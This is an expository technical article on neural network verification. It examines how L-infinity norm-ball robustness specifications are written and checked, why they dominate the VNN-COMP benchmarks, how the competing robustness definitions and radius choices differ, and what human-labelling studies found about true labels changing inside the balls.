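# L-infinity norm balls as specifications for neural network verification: their drawbacks and the alternatives

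## What does a norm-ball specification say, and how is it checked?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has collected, whereas ordinary testing counts the network's mistakes on a finite sample. This makes verification attractive in aviation, robotics and autonomous driving, where one rare failure can matter more than good average performance.

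Verification needs a precise statement to prove. For conventional software, this statement is often easy to write, such as that the program terminates or that the list comes out sorted. For a network that recognises animals, it is hard. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, that specifying correctness would mean defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, and anyone able to do that would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore usually verify something weaker. They take one picture whose label they know and require the network to give the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly, which usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. The pictures within this limit form an L-infinity norm ball.

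A norm-ball specification has two drawbacks. The right answer for some inputs inside the ball can be unclear, and balls small enough to verify contain almost no real inputs apart from the one at the centre. We need to know exactly what the specification contains and how a program checks it to judge how serious these drawbacks are and whether the proposed replacements do better.

### The specification written out

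A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the features are 784 brightness values; a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The network computes the scores in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

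A specification consists of an input region and an output condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls these the precondition and the postcondition. The verification problem is to decide whether every input in the region leads to an output that satisfies the condition. A single counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output violates the condition, is enough to refute the specification.

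In the norm-ball case, let x be the reference input (the labelled example), y its label and ε the radius. Write f_k(x′) for the score that the network gives to label k on input x′. The specification is then:

For all x′ with max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε:  f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every label k ≠ y.

This property is called local robustness. The region is named after the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. The "ball" is a box with equal sides, which is a square for two features, a cube for three, and a 3,072-dimensional hypercube for a small colour image. Every feature may change by the full ε at the same time, each in either direction.

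Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/255 therefore lets each feature move one brightness step up or down, a change too small for anyone to see. With up to three possible values for each of 3,072 features, the ball contains up to 3^3072 distinct images, a number with 1,466 digits, so running the network on all of them is infeasible.

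### A network small enough to check by hand

Bollig gives a ReLU network with two inputs that computes the larger of the two. It has three hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(x₂),  c = ReLU(−x₂),

and its output is a + b − c. A small addition turns it into a classifier of two-pixel images. Let a + b − c be the score for the label "bright", and let the score for "dark" be the constant 0.5. The network then answers "bright" when the brighter pixel exceeds 0.5. Take (0.8, 0.6) as the reference input, with the label "bright".

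The simplest way to verify a property of this network is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it and computes the ranges layer by layer. Here is the calculation for two radii.

| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| a | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
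| b | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| "bright" score, a + b − c | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.4 to 1.4 |

At radius 0.05, the "bright" score cannot fall below 0.65, which is more than 0.5. This proves local robustness for every point in the square, using only a few additions and subtractions.

At radius 0.2 the lower bound is 0.4, which is too low to prove the property. The property still holds, because the first pixel never drops below 0.6, so the larger of the two pixels doesn't either. The bound is loose because a and b both depend on x₂, but interval arithmetic adds their minima as if one image could have both. In fact, a = 0 occurs only where x₂ is at least 0.6, and b = 0.4 only where x₂ is exactly 0.4. For this network, intervals prove the property for every radius below 0.1, while it is true for every radius below 0.3. Above 0.3 it fails. At radius 0.35, for example, the square contains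 the image (0.45, 0.25), whose pixels are both under 0.5, so the network outputs "dark".

Splitting the problem into cases closes the gap. Over the square of radius 0.2, b is always positive and c is always zero, so only the first neuron is undecided. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, that neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, the x₂ terms cancel, and the score is x₁, which is at least 0.6. Where x₁ < x₂, the neuron outputs 0 and the score is x₂, which is larger than x₁ and therefore above 0.6. The score exceeds 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof. However, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce about a billion.

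### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

Interval arithmetic on its own is an incomplete verifier. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that any proof an incomplete verifier finds is valid, but it may fail to find one for a specification that is true. A complete verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, though it may have to search exhaustively. The developers of the verifier PyRAT claim that it is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", in a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Verification is NP-hard even for simple linear output conditions, as Qin and colleagues note, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

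Practical tools combine the approaches. They often begin by looking for a counterexample, because searching takes little compute. The usual search, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that most favours a wrong label, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If it finds an input that the network misclassifies, that input is an adversarial example and disproves the specification. The specification may still be false if it finds none, because the search can get stuck. The tool then bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs. These bounds are generally tighter than plain intervals because terms can cancel, as x₂ did above. If they are still too loose to prove the specification, a complete tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound.

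*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the field's annual contest and gives some idea of what the last step adds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses all three steps, while SuperSimple, a baseline entrant, is designed to stop after the second. On the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, and α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple's shortfall is mostly in proofs, though the comparison is imperfect because it produced results on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24.

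Complete tools also run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial that ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per ball. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 balls undecided, and the share reached 14.33% for one classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the classification holds throughout the ball. Because a timeout doesn't show whether the classification holds, timeouts make certified accuracy understate the true figure by an unknown amount.

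Even so, the methods have scaled considerably. In 2019, Qin and colleagues wrote that complete verification had not worked on networks with more than a few thousand parameters. The 2026 contest included CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

Verifiers have bugs, like any software. A false proof is much harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) notes that the hard instances in existing benchmarks have no known right answer, so a wrong proof can pass unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample. The contest organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and they now include synthetic problems with counterexamples planted in advance. Even a verifier without bugs checks only the property stated in the specification.

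### Why the ball became the standard region

The norm ball comes from research on adversarial examples. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers gave wrong answers on images with small, carefully chosen changes. Many papers on attacks and defences followed. Qin and colleagues describe a problem with this work: researchers measured a network's robustness by attacking it, so a weak attack made a vulnerable network look safe. Only a proof that no attack could succeed would remove the doubt, so verification researchers adopted the region that attackers had been searching. Qin and colleagues observed that, by 2019, verification was still mainly limited to specifications of this type, which require the output to stay the same under some class of changes to the input.

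Norm-ball specifications have remained in use because they are convenient. Each one needs only a labelled example and a radius, so a short script can turn any labelled dataset into thousands of them, and no expert has to say what the network is supposed to do. Specifications for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the oldest benchmark in the field, require more work. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated its properties. One of them requires that when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Writing such a property takes knowledge of aviation, and somebody has to translate it into ranges of distance, angle and speed.

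L-infinity balls also suit verification tools. The condition |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε amounts to two linear inequalities per feature, and the condition that one score exceeds another is linear in the scores. Interval arithmetic starts from such per-feature ranges. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, also favoured norm balls. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that it could refer to only one network at a time and could not mention hidden neurons or link a specification to a dataset. It could easily express a box around a single input, though not concisely. For an input of 792 features, the file runs to a couple of thousand lines. A more expressive version appeared only in 2026.

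These are good reasons to use the ball as a test problem for verifiers, but they are unrelated to whether the inputs in the ball resemble any that the network will receive in use. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the proof.

### An attacker's budget, or a definition of correct behaviour

The ball can describe an attacker who may change each feature by up to ε to make the network give a wrong answer. The radius is then an assumption about the attacker's power, and a proof means that no attacker within that limit can succeed against this particular input. Real attackers may not stay within the limit. The unnatural images in the ball are not a flaw in this use, because an attacker can create them.

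The other use of norm balls is to define correct behaviour. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover the inputs the network will encounter in operation, which they call the data manifold, and that there is no reason to demand anything of the network elsewhere. Usually nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so the most common solution is to approximate it by the union of small regions around each training input. Norm balls serve as these regions, and the label at each centre is treated as correct throughout its ball.

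Both drawbacks mainly affect this second use. If the balls contain almost none of the inputs that the network will meet, then proofs about the balls establish almost nothing about its behaviour in operation. If the right answer changes somewhere inside a ball, a network that meets the specification must misclassify some inputs there. The first drawback does not apply to the attacker reading, but the second still partly does, because an attacker who alters a picture until it really shows something else has not fooled the network by getting a different label.

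A norm ball can model an attacker or the variation in normal operation, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Bollig, for instance, motivates robustness to small perturbations with traffic-sign detection in a self-driving car, and leaves open whether the perturbations come from a vandal or the weather. A vandal is an attacker with a perturbation budget, but weather is part of normal operation, and whether it changes each pixel independently by at most ε is an empirical question.

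### What verifiers had to prove in 2026

The annual contest gives the best available picture of current practice. In 2026 it had 30 benchmarks, up from 25 the year before, with 3,618 instances in total. An instance is one network with one specification and one time limit. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions for 23 of the 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks are grouped below by kind of input region.

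| Input region | Benchmarks | Number | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball around a test image | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, Challenging Certified Training | 6 | 723 |
| Box fitted to changed versions of an input | MetaRoom, safeNLP | 2 | 1,180 |
| Region among the inputs of an image generator | cGAN, LinearizeNN, distribution shift | 3 | 153 |
| Region with no reference input | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, TLL Verify Bench, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve, SAT ReLU | 6 | 604 |
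| More than one kind | Collins RUL CNN, Relusplitter | 2 | 182 |
| Description leaves the kind unclear | CORA, YOLO, ml4acopf, SoundnessBench | 4 | 381 |
| No description | MalBeWare and the six benchmarks of the extended track | 7 | 395 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. VGGNet16 counts as a ball even though some of its specifications let only one pixel, or a random selection of pixels, change, which amounts to a radius of zero for most pixels. The Traffic Signs radii run from 1 to 15, which must refer to the 0 to 255 scale, because a radius of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale would include every possible image. The entries for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet give no radius, but they reuse a 2022 benchmark that had balls of radius 1/255.

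Two of the unclear cases are probably balls as well. CORA requires that no image "within a given input set" be misclassified, without giving the set's shape, and YOLO, an object detector, must withstand "bounded" perturbations in an unnamed norm. The ml4acopf benchmark, which concerns power grids, perturbs a known pattern of electricity demand, so it has a reference input, but its description does not give the region's shape. SoundnessBench consists of synthetic problems for catching faulty verifiers, and its description does not mention the region.

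Two benchmarks mix norm balls with other specifications. Collins RUL CNN predicts the remaining life of aircraft components. Some of its specifications cover a region around a test point, while others fix ranges for the inputs and an expected range for the output. Relusplitter contains harder versions of older instances from both ACAS Xu and image classifiers.

Of the 23 described benchmarks, six certainly use balls around test images, and perhaps eight do, while eleven certainly use something else. The six certain cases account for a fifth of all instances, but that share depends heavily on safeNLP, which alone supplies 1,080 instances. The number of benchmarks is the fairer measure, since the scoring gives each benchmark equal weight within its track. Neither figure measures how robust networks are in general, because proposers pick instances for difficulty. The ViT team, for example, discarded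 images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a basic verifier could already prove robust.

Some of the eleven exceptions arose for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the ball. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles as networks in order to test verifiers, and TLL Verify Bench checks randomly generated inequalities over a fixed square. Others, such as ACAS Xu and cersyve, concern controllers with two to six inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can write down the relevant ranges directly. Among the image-classification benchmarks that use a single, clearly described kind of region, however, six use balls and only two, MetaRoom and distribution shift, use anything else.

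## Which answer does the specification require inside the ball?

The specification given earlier requires the network to give the reference input's label at every point of the ball. Other work uses "robust" for different requirements on the same ball, and a network can meet one of them while violating another. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) found "no consensus on what constitutes robustness to adversarial attacks". Readers need to know which answer the specification required, and at what radius, to interpret a proof of robustness.

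### Four requirements under one name

Here h(x) is the label the network gives to an input x, c(x) is the true label, and f(x) is the network's list of scores. Each condition below applies to every x′ in the ball around the reference input x.

| Requirement | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the ball | h(x′) = c(x) | every point gets the reference input's true label |
| Exact in the ball | h(x′) = c(x′) | every point gets its own true label |
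| No prediction change | h(x′) = h(x) | every point gets the network's own answer at the centre |
| Lipschitz | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | the scores move at most L times as far as the input |

The first two names come from Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. The earlier formula uses the constant form. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, trace that form to a 2015 paper by Feige and colleagues on corrupted inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, argue for the exact form, which they call the error-region definition because a violation is an input that the network gets wrong.

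The prediction-change form does not use true labels. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) attributes it to Szegedy and colleagues and to much of the work that followed them. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, also starts from this form. The Lipschitz form limits how much the scores can change but allows the label to change. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, compares the Lipschitz form with the constant form and two others.

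### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the true label is 1 when x is at or above 0 and 0 otherwise. If the reference input is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the ball is the interval from −0.1 to 0.3, and the true label changes inside it, at 0.

| Classifier | Constant | Exact | No prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 from −0.15 upward | passes | fails, e.g. at −0.05 | passes |
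| Answers 1 from 0 upward (perfect) | fails, e.g. at −0.05 | passes | fails, e.g. at −0.05 |
| Always answers 0 | fails everywhere | fails from 0 upward | passes |

The constant test requires the answer 1 at −0.05, where the correct answer is 0. The first classifier passes this test because of its mistakes, while the perfect classifier fails because it answers correctly at −0.05. The classifier that always answers 0 passes the prediction-change test because its prediction never changes, even though it is wrong at the reference input.

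The constant form is right under one reading, which Diochnos and colleagues describe as the problem of recovering an original input's label from a corrupted copy. If −0.05 is a noisy sensor reading of a true value of 0.1, the correct answer is 1. But −0.05 may also be an accurate reading, in which case the correct answer is 0. The network receives the same number in both cases, so it can give only one answer.

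Gourdeau shows that the constant form can rank a useless classifier above a perfect one. In the example, each input is a string of random bits, the true label is 1 only when three particular bits are all on, and the perturbation flips at most one bit. Under the constant form, the perfect classifier fails on half of all inputs: the 1/8 with all three bits on and the 3/8 with exactly two on. A classifier that always answers 0 fails only on the 1/8 whose true label is 1. Under the exact form, the perfect classifier never fails, and the one that always answers 0 fails on half of all inputs.

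The prediction-change form can also be very misleading. Diochnos and colleagues derive formulas for rules of the same type, in which the label is 1 when certain bits are all on. Suppose the true label depends on 2 bits and the classifier has learned a rule that uses 20. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, but at most 3 on average to reach an input that it gets wrong.

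### When the requirements agree

The first three requirements are identical when two conditions hold. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that the network is right at the centre, so h(x) = c(x). The constant and prediction-change forms then require the same label. The second, which they call truth proximity, is that the true label is the same throughout the ball, so c(x′) = c(x) for every x′. The constant and exact forms are then the same. Diochnos and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

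Running the network once on the reference input checks the first condition, and certified accuracy already includes this check. Nobody can check the second condition this way. If the second condition fails at even one point, the constant form and the exact form require different labels there, so no network can satisfy both. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore call the two definitions contradictory in some respects. They suggest the constant form where a wide margin separates the classes, and the exact form where many inputs lie near the boundary between them.

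Suggala and colleagues proposed a compromise, which Diochnos and colleagues discuss. It counts x′ as a violation only if the network's answer there differs from both c(x) and c(x′). With two labels, this exempts the part of the ball where the true label differs from c(x), because any answer there matches one of the two. In the one-dimensional example, the perfect classifier and the one with threshold −0.15 both pass, and the one that always answers 0 fails. These results are sensible, but computing them still requires the true label of every point.

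### Why verifiers do not use the exact form

A verifier can check the exact form when someone supplies a formula for c. In the one-dimensional example, it would split the ball at 0 and require the answer 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Nobody has such a formula for pictures of dogs and cats, as Bollig noted, and the network was trained to supply the true labels of new pictures.

Asking people for the missing labels does not solve this. A finite number of labels leaves the rest of the ball unlabelled, and people may be unable to label the points. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated queries about handwritten characters, and the queries often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

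The constant form needs only one label per ball, which the dataset already contains. Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce a specification written in Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks. It requires the network to give each image its dataset label under every permitted perturbation. The prediction-change form needs no dataset label, so it also works on unlabelled data. Katz and colleagues, for example, take the label from the network's prediction at the centre of the ball. In both cases, the verifier receives a ball and one label, and searches the ball for a point where the network predicts a different label.

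Diochnos and colleagues recommend separating the definition of robustness from the method of approximating it. On this view, the constant and prediction-change forms are computable approximations of the exact form, and proving either one shows that the network is correct throughout the ball only if the two conditions above hold.

### Limiting the scores instead of the label

The Lipschitz form avoids the conflict at the boundary because it allows the label to change. But it constrains the score, so two classifiers that label every input correctly in the one-dimensional example can differ on whether they satisfy it. One computes the score 0.5 + x and answers 1 when the score is at least 0.5. Its score changes by exactly as much as the input, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. The other's score is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. Just below zero, slightly more than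 0.1 from the reference input, its score has dropped by 1, so it fails for every L below 10.

A simpler version, which Casadio and colleagues call standard robustness, requires the scores to change by at most a fixed amount δ anywhere in the ball. The Lipschitz condition implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no point of the ball is further than ε from the centre. Standard robustness does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because it allows the scores to change by the full δ even at points very close to the centre.

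Casadio and colleagues compare the constant form with a limit on how much the scores can change, using a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A perturbation that lowers the confidence to 49% flips the label to 9 and violates the constant form, although the confidence has barely changed. Another perturbation raises the confidence to 91%, which the constant form permits because the label is still 7. A limit on the change in scores would permit the first perturbation and rule out the second.

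They also measured how much the choice of requirement matters. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images at ε = 0.1. One network, trained to favour the Lipschitz property, met the constant form on 34% of the images, standard robustness with δ = 10 on all of them, and the Lipschitz form with L = 10 on none. Part of this spread comes from the values chosen for δ and L, because at ε = 0.1 a Lipschitz constant of 10 limits the change in the scores to 1, which is ten times stricter than δ = 10.

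A limit on the change in scores is a second number that somebody has to choose, besides the radius. Katz and colleagues checked one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at five arbitrary inputs with a radius of 0.018. Three of the inputs passed with a limit of 0.01 on the change in each score, four passed at 0.02, and all five passed at 0.03. The Lipschitz constant is even harder to choose, because it relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean to let the output probabilities move twice as far as the image.

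These limits do not establish accuracy either, since a network whose scores never change satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 0. Casadio and colleagues still prefer limits on the scores and advise avoiding the constant form where possible, because it can produce contradictory specifications when reference inputs lie near a boundary.

### Nothing in the task fixes the radius

A labelled dataset supplies x and c(x) but not ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. Casadio and colleagues list both among the choices an engineer must make. In the Vehicle code, ε is a parameter that the user sets. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the rules of the annual verification contest allow different radii for different images within a single benchmark.

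One can measure the radius instead of choosing it. Katz and colleagues point out that a binary search with a verifier can find the largest radius at which the network keeps its answer. This describes the network but does not establish what radius it should achieve. In the one-dimensional example, the perfect classifier keeps its answer up to a radius of 0.1, the classifier with threshold −0.15 up to 0.25, and the worst classifier, which always answers 0, at any radius.

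Using the same radius for every input is convenient but hard to justify. Katz and colleagues observe that an input deep inside its class should tolerate large changes, while a tiny radius may be enough for an input near a boundary. They leave open how to choose the inputs and radii. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes a training method that adjusts the radius for each image. The average radius settled at around 11, evidently on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the customary 8. Some images ended far above 8 and others below it.

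Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for some distributions with two fully separated classes, any radius above a critical value, however slightly, makes the best classifier by the robust measure disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. A radius can also be too small. In another of their examples, two oppositely labelled points on the left are 0.2 apart and two on the right are 1.1 apart. The left pair limits the radius to 0.1. A boundary can satisfy this radius everywhere and still pass as close as 0.1 to a point on the right, where a margin of 0.55 is possible.

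Their remedy is to set each radius from the data, as a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap, so the specifications cannot contradict one another, but they can still be wrong. In the one-dimensional case, suppose the nearest example labelled 0 lies at −0.3, which is 0.4 from the reference input. The rule then permits a radius of 0.2, and the ball with that radius crosses the true boundary.

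### The same ε after rescaling

The meaning of ε also depends on the units of the features. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a controller whose inputs include a pitch angle between −0.93 and −0.07 and a horizontal position between 0.48 and 41.7. In these units, a radius of 0.1 is about 12% of the angle's range but only 0.24% of the position's. They therefore rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1 for training. After rescaling, a radius of 0.1 lets the angle change by up to 0.086 and the position by up to 4.1.

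Rescaling makes the radius proportional to each feature's range, but it doesn't show that a change of 4.1 in position is as harmless as a change of 0.086 in angle. If the ranges come from recorded data, the specification also depends on which flights are in that data. A single flight that doubled the range of positions would double the permitted change in position, with no change to ε.

Image preprocessing often subtracts an average brightness and divides by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, a radius of 0.01 after preprocessing is only 0.0025 before it. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a verifier could prove robustness throughout this ball without covering any image file except the reference input.

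How much a given radius allows also depends on the number of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that when a score is a weighted sum of the features, the most it can change within the ball is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each additional feature with a non-zero weight therefore increases this maximum. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 0.1, the corners of the ball are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the centre. With four times as many pixels, the distance is 5.6.

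Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between real-world quantities and the numbers a network receives the "embedding gap". One of their examples is a yes-or-no input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Verifiers usually treat such an input as a continuous range, because splitting it into separate cases takes a lot of computation. A ball around "yes" with a radius below 1 therefore adds only meaningless values such as 0.2, while a radius of 1 also includes "no".

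## Does the true label stay the same across the ball?

A proof of local robustness shows that the network is correct throughout the ball only if every point in the ball has the same true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a "subtle underlying assumption" of the standard formulation. A single image in the ball that people label differently from the image at its center would refute this assumption, and researchers have searched for such images.

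The studies below found many cases where the true label changes within the ball for handwritten digits at radii of 0.3 and 0.4, and some for small colour photographs at 8/255. They did not test 1/255, the radius used for CIFAR-100 in the verification contest.

### Digits that turn into other digits

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer while the true label stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies the reverse case, an "invariance-based adversarial example", in which the true label changes but the network's answer does not.

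The experiments use MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, and begin with a simple classifier that turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the result. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step barely reduces accuracy. It also removes most changes smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.45 to a 1 until people read it as a 4, the first step erases the new strokes and the network receives the original 1.

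A program generates altered digits for testing real networks. It takes a test digit and looks for the most similar training image with a different label. It may rotate the training image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, and shear or resize it. It then moves each pixel value of the test digit towards that of the matched image, by at most ε. The program doesn't use a network to make these changes, so the same altered digits can be used to test any classifier.

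*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, extended this work. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one.

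| Radius | Changed label, automatic method | Changed label, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The labelling task itself was easy, since everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The 21% is uncertain because Jacobsen and colleagues give the same figure in a table but write in the text that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of 100 images.

Because the researchers picked the test digits at random, these rates estimate the fraction of balls that contain an image with a different true label. They are probably underestimates, because a failed attempt to find such an image doesn't show that the ball contains none. At radius 0.4, the automatic method evidently missed many images that a person with an image editor could find.

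Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (their introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is sound. The network nearly always gave the label the specification required, but people often no longer thought that label was right.

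Networks built for robustness also did worse than an undefended one. Among digits whose label had changed at radius 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while a robust design called Binary-ABS agreed on 8%. At radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33%, and a network trained on images attacked at that radius agreed on 0%. The comparison at 0.3 is less reliable because it uses few images and the 2019 version also reported 0% for its undefended network.

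### Why a radius that is too large forces mistakes

These results follow from a general argument. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives the input x a different recognisable label:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ over all changes Δ for which x + Δ belongs to another class.

Let x₂ be the nearest such input. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, and a network that is robust throughout the ball must wrongly give x₂ the label of x. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₂, and the network can satisfy the specification without mislabeling any input in the ball. But some harmless changes may be larger than ε*(x). The ball excludes these too, so the network may misclassify the changed inputs without violating the specification.

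Large harmless changes are common in photographs. In an example from *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change some pixel value in a picture of rose hips by 240/255 and leave the fruit recognisable. A different change of the same size turns the picture into another class, so a ball large enough to include the blur also includes the change of class. Much smaller changes can matter too. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, although random noise of that size is meaningless.

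A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had one could classify every new input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the closest example. Bollig raised much the same difficulty about defining dogs and cats mathematically.

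A network can be this wrong and still score well on the test set because the test set contains no images of this kind. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a digit with faint grey strokes never appears. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small mathematical model. Suppose one feature is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the dataset, although the two are almost unrelated elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a certified accuracy of 99% at radius 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can flip that feature's sign. Yet changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 can flip the true label. Certified accuracy does not count the resulting errors, because it is calculated on the assumption that the original test label is correct for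 the whole ball.

### Colour photographs at 8/255

On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is about 77 brightness steps out of 255. Work on colour photographs usually allows 8 steps, and label changes are harder to find there. The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained what was then the most robust network for this task and attacked it on all 10,000 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images.

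Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. An image was valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe two kinds:

- **Deceptive** images, 39% of the invalid ones, show an object of the wrong class. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In some cases the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the original did not have.
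- **Ambiguous** images show no clear object at all.

The norm-ball specification requires an answer that people consider wrong for a deceptive image, and a definite answer for an ambiguous image, which may not have a right one. The network's answer changed along with people's, so these are not invariance-based examples. The benchmark counts the change as a failure, although in the deceptive cases the network's new answer was arguably correct for the altered image.

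The 2,629 images are the network's failures and not a random sample, so the 28% figure does not apply to attacked images in general. It is safer to divide by all 10,000 test images, which means that about 7% of the balls contain an image that the panel could not reliably identify, and nearly 3% contain a deceptive one. The true shares could be higher, because nobody searched the other 7,371 balls for images that confuse people. They could also be somewhat lower, because the labellers misidentified some of the original photographs too, and an image that was unrecognisable before the attack is not evidence about the ball.

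Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would, on average, label 90.46% of the full set of attacked images correctly. Their participants averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images they saw, and the estimate assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The result is close to the limit of about 90% that the researchers had predicted for networks with unlimited training compute. They take this as a sign that perfect robustness at 8/255 is impossible because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. The exact percentage deserves little weight because there were only three participants, all from the research team, but the deceptive images themselves are hard to dismiss.

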